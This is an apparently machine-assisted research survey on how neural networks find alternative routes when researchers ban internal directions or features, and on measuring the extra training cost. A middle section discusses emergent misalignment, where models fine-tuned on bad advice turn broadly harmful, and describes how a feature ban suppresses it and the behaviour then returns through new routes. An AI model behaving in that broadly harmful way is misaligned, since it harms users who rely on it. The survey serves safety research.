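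When Fel and colleagues repeatedly applied linear deletion to their bird classifiers, the cosine similarity between the background and bird directions rose from 0.14 to 0.44 in one architecture and from 0.04 to 0.39 in the other. A later deletion would therefore have removed part of what the networks needed to recognise birds. This overlap isn't inevitable, since it stayed below 0.1 in a language model that the researchers fine-tuned under a ban.

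### Using up the alternatives

A single ban shows at most one other route. To learn more about how many there are, researchers can train a series of networks and bar each one from the main directions that earlier networks used. They can apply these projections to the inputs, or to the gradients and weights. (Deleting only part of a mechanism's gradient may merely delay it.)

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer to classify images from 2,048 numbers supplied by a larger, frozen image model. They then applied the ban to the input, deleting the few directions that the network's weights relied on most, and trained a second one-hidden-layer network on what was left. The second network still classified the images well.

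The network trained after the deletion also made some different mistakes from the first network. Morwani and colleagues measured this as the share of the more accurate network's mistakes that the other network avoided. On a two-class set of photographs, the share was 21 per cent for the network trained after the deletion and 4 per cent for an ordinary rerun, which serves as a baseline because any two independently trained networks disagree a little. Most mistakes were still shared, so the new route probably had much in common with the old one.

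Morwani and colleagues also proved a result about data in which one feature separates the classes with a straight boundary and others can separate them only with curved ones. In the limit of infinite width, and if training converges, the first network relies only on the simple feature, no matter how many others could also separate the classes. The next network, trained after a projection removes the simple feature, has to use the others. Ordinary training can therefore fail to reveal that alternative solutions exist.

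In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) ran the procedure for up to 50 rounds. Each training example joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, but ordinary networks use only the digit.

In each round, Yunis trained a four-layer network from fresh weights, then used singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix into components ranked by strength. Each component maps one input direction to one output direction. At every training step in later rounds, Yunis removed the three strongest input directions found in each earlier round from both the gradients and the weights, in every layer except the last.

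To find out which half of the image a network used, Yunis swapped either the digits or the photographs between the classes and left everything else unchanged. In early rounds, swapping the digits produced almost 100 per cent errors, while swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors on 60 per cent of examples or more, and the effect of swapping the digits declined. A simple classifier trained on the networks' middle layers told cars from trucks with 69.3 per cent accuracy for late rounds and 65.1 per cent for early ones. This difference is consistent with greater use of the photographs in later rounds, but it is small given that late-round results varied by about 4 points between seeds.

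The number of solutions depends on the performance threshold. Training error was close to zero in every round, so by that standard each round produced another solution. Error on new examples rose with each round, so a threshold on that error would have excluded some of the later networks. Yunis attributes the rise to the greater difficulty of the photographs.

The networks also began using the photographs only when little usable signal was left in the digits. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer looked like detectors for the two digits, and later rounds produced detectors for finer and finer curves. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) reports the same problem with an early version of its method, which trained models one after another on images made of several parts. Each model used another pixel of the same digit and never switched to a different part of the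 image. Many successful rounds are therefore poor evidence of many mechanisms, since a network banned from using one version of a mechanism will often learn the nearest variant.

The form of the projection also matters. Yunis tried treating each weight matrix as one long list of numbers and deleting earlier directions from that list, but those networks never learned much about the photographs. A hidden layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, so a network can easily avoid a few directions in that space without changing what it responds to. Deleting an input direction from the matrix is much more restrictive because it removes the layer's entire response to that pattern. The failure of the list version also shows that repeated training alone doesn't explain the shift to the photographs.

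Even the matrix version seems to have achieved little in larger networks. Yunis trained ten 18-layer image classifiers in successive rounds, combined their internal features, and tested how well a simple classifier could use them to sort a different set of images into 100 categories. It was 30.4 per cent accurate, compared with 29.8 per cent using features from ten ordinary reruns. The networks' internal responses were also about as similar to each other as the reruns' were.

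Yunis thinks the networks probably got around the ban by learning permuted copies of the same features. If two hidden units swap places along with all their connections, the network computes the same function, but its weight vectors point in different directions. This makes a ban on directions easy to evade inside a network, but harder to evade at the input, where a given pixel means the same thing in every run. That may be partly why the digit experiment worked, since its first layer read the pixels directly.

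The larger networks could still learn alternative solutions. When Yunis instead penalised similarity between a new network's internal responses and those of earlier networks, accuracy on the same test rose to 35.7 per cent. This measure of similarity ignores the order of the hidden units, so swapping them no longer lowers the penalty. The same penalty did not improve small language models, whose internal responses became dissimilar by this measure while their predictions stayed much the same.

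## Tracing the new route in a language model

Yunis could only guess how the larger image classifiers had got around their ban. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) banned a small set of a language model's internal features to prevent a behaviour called emergent misalignment. When the behaviour returned, they ran a series of tests to locate the new route.

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that a language model acquires from fine-tuning (further training) on narrow examples of bad conduct. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. About 20 per cent of its answers to selected questions unrelated to code were then misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning.

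A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers call these directions features, and a feature's activation measures how strongly it is present at a token.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and identified the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu adapted this method to choose what to ban.

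### Choosing the features

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model, and a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the output of layer 20. The researchers first fine-tuned the model without a ban for one epoch on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. They then narrowed down the features in three steps.

1. They ran the original and the misaligned model on 44 test prompts and compared each feature's average activation. They kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
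2. They steered each of these features, which means adding a multiple of its direction to every token's vector. They pushed the original model the way fine-tuning had moved the feature, to see whether this induced misalignment, and pushed the misaligned model the opposite way, to see whether this repaired it. About 40 features from each group went through to the next step.
3. They tried a range of steering strengths and ruled out any that made more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Among the features that could still both induce and repair misalignment, they chose the 20 that repaired it best.

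The steering tests matter because fine-tuning changes many features that have little to do with the behaviour.

### The penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fine-tuned the original model again, with a penalty added to the ordinary loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · L_block

L_block = average over answer tokens of [ Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² for k in K⁺, plus Σ max(0, zₖ⁰ − zₖ)² for k in K⁻ ].

Here zₖ is the activation of feature k in the model being trained, and zₖ⁰ is its activation in the original model on the same text. K⁺ contains the chosen features that rise with misalignment, and K⁻ contains those that fall. The penalty is the squared distance each feature has moved in the misaligned direction, summed over the 20 features. For example, if a feature in K⁺ has an activation of 2.0 in the original model, it adds 0.25 to the sum when its activation rises to 2.5 in the model being trained,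 and nothing when it drops to 1.5.

This soft ban applies at only one layer, so it gives layers 21 to 32 no training signal.

### Results after one epoch

Without the penalty, 40 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers to a separate set of 29 prompts were misaligned, as judged by two other language models. With λ at 1,000, the rate was 21 per cent, and the share of incoherent answers barely rose. With λ at 100,000, the rate was 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were incoherent.

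The 20 features came from the financial model alone, but banning them also worked in models trained on other kinds of bad advice. With λ at 13,000, the ban reduced misalignment by an average of 93 per cent over six domains. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the fine-tuning task fell by 4.14 per cent relative to the unbanned models. Good performance on that task means giving bad advice in the domain the model trained on. The ban had to preserve that advice while stopping it from spreading elsewhere, which is harder than making the model behave well in every domain.

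Penalising 20 randomly chosen features did not reduce misalignment. This is a weak sham ban, however. Only a few features are active on any given token, so most of a random 20 would probably be silent on financial text, and a penalty on them would constrain almost nothing. Two other comparisons are more demanding:

- Penalising the 20 features whose activations had changed most, without testing them by steering, reduced misalignment only partly.
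- Penalising the original 20 features after randomly reassigning them between K⁺ and K⁻ worked much less well than the correct assignment. This control uses the same features and the same formula, so it is good evidence that the direction of movement matters and that the ban does more than hold the model still.

### The return of the behaviour

One epoch was only about 92 training steps, with 5,900 examples in batches of 64. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. After two epochs with λ at 3,000, about 32 per cent of answers were misaligned. The short runs had reduced the learning rate to zero by the end of their single epoch, while the longer runs kept it constant at half the short runs' starting rate. The first epoch therefore involved roughly the same amount of change in both, and each later epoch added about as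 much again.

The behaviour returned even though the banned model already gave bad financial advice, which was all its training data called for. The ordinary loss was slightly higher under the ban, which left an error for gradient descent to reduce. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that general misalignment achieves a lower loss than a narrow solution confined to the training domain. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss by returning to general misalignment, much as it reduced the leftover error by rerouting in the two-layer linear network.

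The first possibility to rule out is that the banned features had become active again. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout the longer runs, so they had not done so on the training text. But the penalty covers only the answers in that text, which are all about finance, and the researchers measured misalignment on other prompts, where the features could still have been active. Measuring the 20 activations on the test prompts would have completed the manipulation check.

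Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations, any of which could be true together:

- The features changed meaning. Fine-tuning may have altered the model's internal representations so much that the 20 directions no longer corresponded to the original mechanism.
- Other features took over at the same layer. The first 20 layers may have learned to send the signal through features outside the banned set, or through directions that the dictionary describes poorly.
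- Later layers compensated. Layers 21 to 32 may have learned to produce misaligned answers despite the ban at layer 20.

### Did the features change meaning?

The evidence against this explanation is limited. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that the autoencoder could still reconstruct the vectors at layer 20 accurately after extended training. They also cited earlier work, including *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024). In two model families, Kissane and colleagues replaced a chat model's internal vectors with reconstructions by an autoencoder trained on the corresponding base model. The chat model predicted text about as well as it did with reconstructions by an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. The transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much between the base and chat versions.

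Good reconstruction shows that the dictionary can still describe the vectors, but not that each entry still means the same thing. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In a late layer, the internal vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 to the originals, but the similarity between the feature activations fell to 0.557. This drop shows that feature activations can change a lot while the underlying vectors change little. It doesn't prove that the features changed meaning, since the model may have used the same features on different occasions.

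A more direct test would be to steer the original 20 features in the model whose misalignment had returned and check whether this still induced and repaired the behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the old features with new ones later in the diagnosis, but reused the old features' scores from before the ban.

### Freezing the later layers

To test whether the later layers were responsible, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the long runs with layers 21 to 32 frozen. Misalignment still returned, so its return does not require the later layers to adapt.

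This doesn't rule out a contribution from the later layers when they are free to change. Freezing them is a second ban, and a network that can't use one route may use another that it otherwise wouldn't. The one-epoch results suggest that the later layers make some difference. With those layers frozen, the penalty cut misalignment from 38 to 3 per cent and incoherence stayed near its usual level, a much better result than when all layers were trained.

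The frozen runs are also evidence against one version of the changed-meaning explanation, although Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not use them that way. A feature's effect on the answer depends on what the later layers do with it. If those layers are unchanged, the same vectors at layer 20 lead to the same answer as before. However, earlier layers might have started to activate the features in response to different text, which would change the features' meaning in another sense.

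### Patching in the original model's activity

Patching lets researchers examine the network that rerouted, without retraining it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu took the model with 32 per cent misalignment and replaced parts of its internal activity with the original model's activity on the same text.

In one experiment, the researchers patched only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time, and let the model write its answer normally. Patching a layer before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or a later one. They regard this as weak evidence that the early layers set up the behaviour. It may be even weaker than that, because a patch at layer 5 affects how 27 later layers process the prompt, whereas a patch at layer 25 affects only seven. Early patches would therefore tend to have a larger effect wherever the new route was.

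The other, much more informative experiment replaced the vector at layer 20 with the one the original model would have had, at every token of the answer, and left all later layers unchanged. Misalignment fell from about 32 per cent to zero. No answers were incoherent, and the model refused in only 2 per cent of cases.

The later layers therefore can't produce the misalignment from the original model's vectors. They depend on something that the retrained early layers supply at layer 20. They may still have learned to use that signal in a new way, so the experiment rules them out as the sole cause but not as part of the route. It also doesn't identify the features involved, because the patch replaces the whole vector, which would remove both new features and old features with new meanings.

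### Searching again and widening the ban

After tracing the signal to layer 20 or earlier, Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched for features again, this time comparing the original model with the one whose misalignment had returned. They scored each feature by how many percentage points of misalignment it could induce in the original model, plus how many it could remove from the misaligned one. The 20 best features from the new search averaged 14, compared with 24 for the original set.

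The new features were weaker, but they could still control the behaviour. They may have been weaker partly because the second misaligned model had less misalignment to remove. The score includes steering the original model, so any new feature that scored well on that part could already produce misalignment before fine-tuning. The first ban would then have missed existing alternatives, and training would not have had to create a mechanism from scratch.

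Steering shows what a feature can do, but not whether the rerouted network relied on it. To test that, Ustaomeroglu and Qu started again from the original model and banned features from both searches together during training. Misalignment was lower than under the first ban at every stage of the longer runs and at each penalty strength they compared.

This is the best evidence that the new features were part of the route, because it comes from intervening on them during training. But the combined set contained 100 features and the original only 20. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found elsewhere that larger sets generally reduce misalignment more, wherever the features come from, and also tend to make the model worse at its fine-tuning task. To separate the effect of the new features from the effect of set size, they would have needed a long run with a different set of 100 features, chosen without using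 the model whose misalignment had returned.

They concluded that the early layers had learned other ways to represent the signal at or before layer 20. The evidence for that location is strong, but the evidence that the signal moved to different features is moderate, and some of the old features may also have changed meaning.

### A ban that held

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tried a hard ban in a different model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. Nadaf used the differences in its internal activity to define a small set of directions, then deleted them with a projection at three layers throughout fine-tuning on bad advice.

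The ban cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. After a second epoch it was 0.024 per cent, compared with 25.3 per cent without the ban. But the ban also prevented the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on, and its score for giving that advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This result is therefore poor evidence that no other route exists, because a model that hasn't learned the bad advice has nothing to generalise from.

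The ban's effect also depended on where it was applied. When Nadaf removed the same directions from the weights' gradients instead of the activations, misalignment was 26.6 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent without the ban. Training could still change the vectors feeding into the restricted weights, as it could when the query and key weights were frozen.

Deleting the directions from a model that had already become misaligned removed only 36 per cent of the misalignment, a very different result from banning them during training. The finished model may have had other ways to produce the behaviour, or the deletion may have been less effective at that stage.

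### A handle on the behaviour, but not its only cause

The longer runs in *BLOCK-EM* show that the conclusion that emergent misalignment depends on 20 features holds only for training of about 92 steps, or one epoch. The evidence after one epoch was persuasive because steering the features produced and removed the behaviour, banning them nearly eliminated it, and banning random features did nothing. If the features also did not become more active on the test prompts in the longer runs, fine-tuning could produce broad misalignment without increasing their activity, given more time.

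Short runs are especially likely to mislead here because misalignment develops late. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned (2026)* reports that models mastered the fine-tuning task before they became misaligned, and that stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases. In a short run, a ban that only delays misalignment can look like one that prevents it. The timing may also differ between datasets, since *An Emergent Mirage (2026)* found the behaviour highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

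If raising a feature makes the original model misaligned, that feature is sufficient to cause misalignment in that model, but other features may be too. The steering results therefore did not show that the 20 features were the only cause. Wang and colleagues had found ten features in GPT-4o that could each cause misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found that steering a single feature could induce misalignment in up to 62 per cent of answers, or return a misaligned model to nearly its original rate of misalignment.

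Repair by steering, like ablation, tests only a network that has already been trained. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose their 20 features by studying a model trained without a ban, so their search favoured the route that a model learns first in ordinary training. The features that took over became prominent only after the ban penalised that route.

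## Measuring search cost

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu banned 20 features, misalignment nearly disappeared for one epoch but came back with more training. A ban like this mainly adds a search cost, which is the extra training (steps, data, restarts or tuning) a network needs to reach a solution. Search cost is separate from whether a solution exists under the ban and from how good the solution is once training finds it.

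Long multiplication shows how a solution can exist but be hard for training to find. According to *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), a 12-layer transformer fails to learn to multiply two four-digit numbers under standard fine-tuning. A 2-layer model reaches 99 per cent accuracy if it is also trained to predict an intermediate value that summarises the digit products needed so far. The larger model can probably represent a solution too, since its extra layers could pass their input along unchanged, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

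A ban can also slow training without making the network less accurate in the end. In the network with two thermometers, banning the first one doubled the training time, from 11 steps to 22, but the error still shrinks towards zero if training continues.

### Four measures

The most direct measure of search cost is the number of steps needed to reach a performance threshold with the ban, divided by the number needed without it. For the thermometers, this ratio is 2. *COCO*, a platform for comparing optimisation algorithms (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), recommends measuring how long an algorithm takes to reach a fixed target, because the result is easy to interpret, for example as "twice as slow".

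Steps are a fair unit only if they take the same time in both conditions. Frozen-QK, for example, ran each step faster than the standard transformer, so it could take somewhat more steps and still finish sooner. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes AlgoPerf, a benchmark that avoids this problem by measuring wall-clock time to the target. A network can also cross the threshold and then fall back below it. One remedy is to require several successive evaluations above the threshold.

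Researchers who train large models often report the loss gap at equal compute instead, but its size depends on when they measure it. In the thermometer example, the errors with and without the ban are 0.31 and 0.09 at step 11, and 0.10 and 0.01 at step 22. Hansen and colleagues object that such gaps are hard to interpret, because nobody knows in advance how much harder it is to halve a loss. One way to avoid this problem is to find when the run without the ban had the loss that the run with the ban has now. The thermometer network trained with the ban has about the same error at step 22 as the one trained without it had at step 10 or 11, which again gives a ratio of roughly 2.

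A loss gap also mixes search cost with the quality of the solution found. If the gap keeps closing, the banned network is just slower to train. If a gap remains after both loss curves have flattened, training with the ban has reached a worse solution, and more steps of the same kind won't help.

When training sometimes fails altogether, the share of seeds that succeed is a useful measure, but it has to be compared with the share that succeed without the ban. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten ordinary training runs at each of five Pythia model sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to finish a repeated sequence of numbers, while all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. A few failures under a ban would therefore be weak evidence of the ban's effect at the smaller sizes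 but much stronger evidence at the larger ones.

Success rates estimated from few seeds are imprecise. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) notes that 10 successes in 10 runs are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 69.2 per cent. Hansen and colleagues note that 4 successes in 15 runs do not differ significantly from 0 in 15.

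Finally, researchers can count the tuning trials they needed before training worked. Tuning can affect the other measures so much that it hides the effect of the ban. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic at six learning rates, without a ban. The average time to generalise ranged from about 136,000 steps at the lowest rate to about 200 at the highest. Researchers who test a ban only at the learning rate that suits ordinary training could therefore overestimate its search cost many times over.

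AlgoPerf's scores account for all the tuning an algorithm needs for each task, as *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) explains. To set the original targets, the benchmark's designers ran 200 trials for every combination of algorithm and task, according to *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023). Few interpretability researchers can run that many, but they can give the banned and unbanned networks the same number of trials over equally wide ranges of settings, and report that number.

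### Runs that never finish

Suppose ten runs without the ban all reach the threshold, taking 10,000 steps on average. With the ban, four of ten runs reach it, taking 30,000 steps on average, and the researchers stop the other six at 60,000 steps.

Comparing only the successful runs gives a ratio of 3, but it leaves out 360,000 of the 480,000 steps spent under the ban. With this method, a shorter cutoff also makes search under a ban look faster, because it turns slow successes into failures and removes them from the average.

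Someone who wants one working network can restart with a new seed after each failure. If a share p of runs succeeds, there will be (1 − p)/p failures on average before the first success, so

expected cost = average steps in a successful run + ((1 − p)/p) × average steps in a failed run.

In the example this is 30,000 + (0.6/0.4) × 60,000 = 120,000 steps, so the ratio is 12. Hansen and colleagues use this formula and note that dividing the total steps in all runs by the number of successes gives the same result (480,000/4 = 120,000).

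*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) reports the average for successful runs and a second average that counts every unfinished run as if it had finished at the cutoff.

| Summary of the same ten banned runs | Steps | Ratio to unbanned runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the successful runs | 30,000 | 3 |
| Average with unfinished runs counted as 60,000 | 48,000 | 4.8 |
| Expected cost with restarts | 120,000 | 12 |

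The middle figure is a lower limit on how long the average run would take without a cutoff. This figure cannot exceed the cutoff, however hard the ban makes the search, so the ratio in this example cannot exceed 6.

The restart figure can be too high or too low. If the six failed runs would all have finished at 70,000 steps, letting them continue would have brought the average to 54,000 steps, a ratio of only 5.4. Hansen and colleagues warn that the formula tends to be too pessimistic when researchers impose a cutoff just for the comparison and fewer than half the runs succeed. If the four successes all came at almost exactly 30,000 steps, stopping every run there would also have reduced the expected total to about 75,000 steps. The researchers would have to check that earlier cutoff on fresh seeds, though, because they would have chosen it after seeing when these runs succeeded.

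With ten runs per condition, the difference in success rates is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.011). The size of the search cost is much less certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a success rate of 4 in 10 extends from about 12 to 74 per cent. Even if the average times are held fixed, the ratio could be anywhere between about 5 and 46.

If every banned run fails, the restart formula divides by zero and can't estimate the search cost, but the runs still set a lower limit on it. Ten failures out of ten rule out success rates above about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With a cutoff of 60,000 steps, the expected search cost with restarts is then at least about 170,000 steps, or 17 times the unbanned cost. No number of failures can prove that the search cost is infinite.

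The full curve conveys more than any single average. It plots the share of all runs, including unfinished ones, that have succeeded by each step. Readers can use it to apply a different cutoff and to see whether runs were still succeeding when the experiment stopped. This matters most where training barely succeeds. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reran ten training configurations with five seeds each and found that the standard deviation of the time to generalise was typically 8 per cent of the mean. In a configuration close to the point where generalisation stops, it was 18 per cent, and chance could decide whether a run generalised within the 150,000-step limit.

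### Removing part of the gradient

Grokking, the delayed shift from memorising to generalising, makes a good test of these measures because it is slow even without a ban. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the wait between memorising and generalising as

delay = max(0, E_val − E_train),

where E_train is the first epoch with 99 per cent accuracy on the training data and E_val the first with 98 per cent on unseen data. Reporting this delay as well as the total time helps to tell a ban that hinders generalisation from one that slows all learning down.

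Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers with about 300,000 weights to do two or three arithmetic tasks at once, modulo 97: adding two numbers, multiplying them and, in the three-task version, adding their squares. Xu counted a network as having grokked if its accuracy on unseen pairs was at least 98 per cent for three evaluations in a row, and dated the grokking to the step when accuracy first reached 90 per cent.

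Xu recorded the path that the weights took during training and used principal component analysis to find its main directions. The intervention then weakened the part of each gradient that lay outside those directions:

new gradient = g − f·g⊥.

Here g is the ordinary gradient, g⊥ is the part of g outside the main directions, and f is the share of g⊥ removed. Setting f = 1 projects the gradient onto the main directions, while f = 0.1 leaves g⊥ at 90 per cent of its strength.

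With two tasks and f = 0.25, grokking took 70 to 140 per cent longer. In one run, the time to grok rose from about 13,900 steps to 23,700. When Xu used the same strength but chose the main directions at random, grokking was not delayed.

The random version is a weaker control than it appears because it probably changed the training steps very little. A few random directions among 300,000 contain almost none of the gradient, so removing a quarter of everything outside them shrinks nearly the whole gradient by a quarter. The networks trained with AdamW, an optimiser that largely cancels a uniform reduction because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The targeted version, by contrast, changed the balance between the main directions and everything else. A fairer control would leave as much of the gradient untouched as the targeted version does, but along directions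 unrelated to the path.

Xu then varied the share removed in finer steps. The table gives the results for three tasks.

| Share removed | Addition | Multiplication | Sum of squares | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25,600 | 18,200 | 23,400 | – |
| 1% | 35,200 | 21,200 | 28,800 | 27% |
| 2% | 42,400 | 30,200 | 36,000 | 62% |
| 3% | 35,000 | 29,000 | 33,600 | 45% |
| 5% | 35,400 | 26,800 | 33,800 | 43% |
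| 7% | 56,000 | 44,600 | 49,600 | 124% |
| 10%, 15% and 25% | Not within 60,000 | Not within 60,000 | Not within 60,000 | – |

These are single runs with one seed, and the smaller delays may be noise. Elsewhere in the paper, an unmodified run with the same seed and weight decay takes 30,500 steps to learn addition, compared with 25,600 here. Runs with two other seeds take 19,000 and 13,900. The delay also doesn't rise steadily with the share removed, although Xu says it does.

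### Was the removed gradient necessary?

Xu concludes that the removed part of the gradient is "causally necessary" for grokking. The three-task failures can't support that, because the experiment stopped at 60,000 steps. With 7 per cent removed, addition succeeded only 4,000 steps before the cutoff, about 20,000 steps later than with 5 per cent removed. If removing 10 per cent delayed it by even another 5,000 steps, it would miss the cutoff and count as a failure.

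Slow grokking is also normal in these networks. When Xu left the gradient unchanged but reduced weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1, the three tasks took between about 146,000 and 232,000 steps to grok, within a limit of 250,000. With a limit of 60,000, all of those runs would have counted as failures. For addition, the runs with 10 per cent removed therefore show only that the cost ratio is above 60,000/25,600, or about 2.3.

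Partial removal cannot make a solution impossible, which is another reason to interpret the failures as search cost. When f is below 1, training can still move the weights in every direction, so every solution that existed before still exists. A small step against the new gradient also still lowers the loss, because the new gradient's overlap with the ordinary gradient is |g∥|² + (1 − f)|g⊥|², where g∥ is the part along the main directions and g⊥ is the rest. This overlap is positive whenever the ordinary gradient is nonzero. AdamW's rescaling complicates the path but doesn't rule out any weight settings. Partial removal can still make a solution slower to find or steer training towards another one.

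The two-task runs more directly contradict the claim that grokking needs more than 90 per cent of the outside gradient. Grokking took longer as the share removed rose to 7 per cent, where addition took 42,600 steps, and didn't happen within 50,000 steps at 10, 15 or 25 per cent. But with 50 per cent removed, the network grokked after 36,900 steps. Xu suggests that the larger change pushes training onto an alternative route. That may be right, but with one run at each strength, chance could also explain why this run grokked and those at 10 to 25 per cent didn't.

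Removing 25 per cent also produced different results between the two-task experiments. It delayed grokking to 23,700 steps in the first and prevented it within 50,000 steps in the second, although both used the same seed and weight decay. Xu doesn't explain the difference, so the apparent sharp threshold near 10 per cent may depend on details of the procedure.

Xu's single-task study has more seeds, but its strongest intervention is weak evidence that the specific directions are needed. Removing 75 per cent of the gradient outside those directions delayed grokking by only 20 to 25 per cent, while a control with random directions changed the timing by less than 50 steps at intermediate strengths. Removing all of the outside gradient prevented grokking in all 12 runs, and Xu describes necessity as confirmed. But the control also prevented grokking at full strength. Both versions then confine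 training to 16 directions out of about 290,000, which Xu acknowledges is too restrictive whichever directions they are, so only the delays are informative about the specific directions.

The cost ratio can be below 1, as it was when Yildirim's spherical constraint sped up learning of modular addition. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes earlier work in which removing the gradient component that points along the current weights made networks generalise much faster.

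### Supplying the mechanism

The opposite experiment gives the network a working mechanism from the first step and measures how much of the usual delay disappears. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, did this with parts of the induction circuit.

Two-layer attention-only transformers were trained on sequences of three images. The first two were labelled, and the third was unlabelled but from the same class as one of them. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label. In ordinary training, accuracy stalled at 50 per cent while the network guessed between the two labels in the prompt, then rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

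Singh and colleagues clamped parts of the circuit by overwriting chosen internal values with the correct ones throughout training, while the rest of the network learned normally.

| Part supplied | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| None | A plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token, in one head | Much the same |
| The first layer's whole contribution | A transition lasting about 75,000 iterations |
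| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a transition lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Finding the matching label | Smooth learning with no plateau |
| The first layer's contribution and copying | Nearly smooth learning |

Learning to attend to the previous token evidently wasn't the main obstacle. Singh and colleagues concluded that the abrupt change comes from three interdependent parts: the first layer's contribution, the second layer's matching, and the copying.

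They illustrate this with a model whose output is a product of three learned quantities. In its simplest form, the output is abc and the target is 1, so the gradient for a is proportional to bc. If all three start at 0.1, that factor is 0.01 and a hardly moves. Fixing c at 1 raises the factor to 0.1, and fixing both b and c at 1 raises it to 1. The same effect slowed rerouting in the two-layer linear network when its reading weight was small. The delay therefore doesn't divide into a fixed share for each part, because the time one part saves depends on what else the network already has.

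How researchers supply a mechanism affects the result. Singh and colleagues first tried copying the first layer's weights from a fully trained network. The second layer learned much faster when both networks had started from the same weights than when they had started from different seeds, because networks store the same information in different directions. So they overwrote activations instead. Even then, supplying the first layer's output made the task somewhat easier than normal, because the clamp separated two kinds of information that a network usually has to disentangle. When they forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower. They suspect that some of those heads had been helping the network learn to copy. Forcing a mechanism on too many components also prevents whatever those components would otherwise do.

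A gentler method adds a bonus to the attention scores of the right tokens and lets the network learn the rest. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) introduced interventions of this kind and identified slow learning of attention patterns as a key bottleneck in several algorithmic tasks.

Baherwani and colleagues applied it to a task where they knew the right pattern. The network reads a row of random bits and must produce a second row of the same length. Each new bit records whether certain bits of the first row contain an odd number of ones. With 16 bits per row and each new bit depending on 8 bits of the first row, an ordinary transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. With the bonus, it converged in under 1,000.

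The ordinary network never finished, so under the rules for unfinished runs, the speedup is more than tenfold, with no known upper limit. The bonus also gives the network information about which bits matter, and finding those bits is most of the problem. The result shows that the remaining calculation is easy to learn. It doesn't show that every solution needs this attention pattern, or how long training would take if researchers banned the pattern.

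In another of their tasks, the search took longer as the input grew. A rule updates each cell in a row based on that cell and its two neighbours, and the network has to predict the following rows. The initial plateau was longer for longer rows, and with 512 cells no network made progress in 10,000 steps. The pattern was equally simple at every length, but the network had to find it among more cells. With the bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of length.

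How long the search takes also depends on the architecture. On an easier version of the odd-or-even task, with 16 bits, 3 of them relevant, a one-layer transformer succeeded, while versions with 8 and 12 layers did not within 10,000 steps, even though the deeper networks can represent the shallow one's solution. MLP-Mixer, a design that replaces attention with learned connections between positions, learned the task about ten times faster than the transformer. Finding the right attention pattern is therefore slow for a transformer, but the task doesn't require attention.

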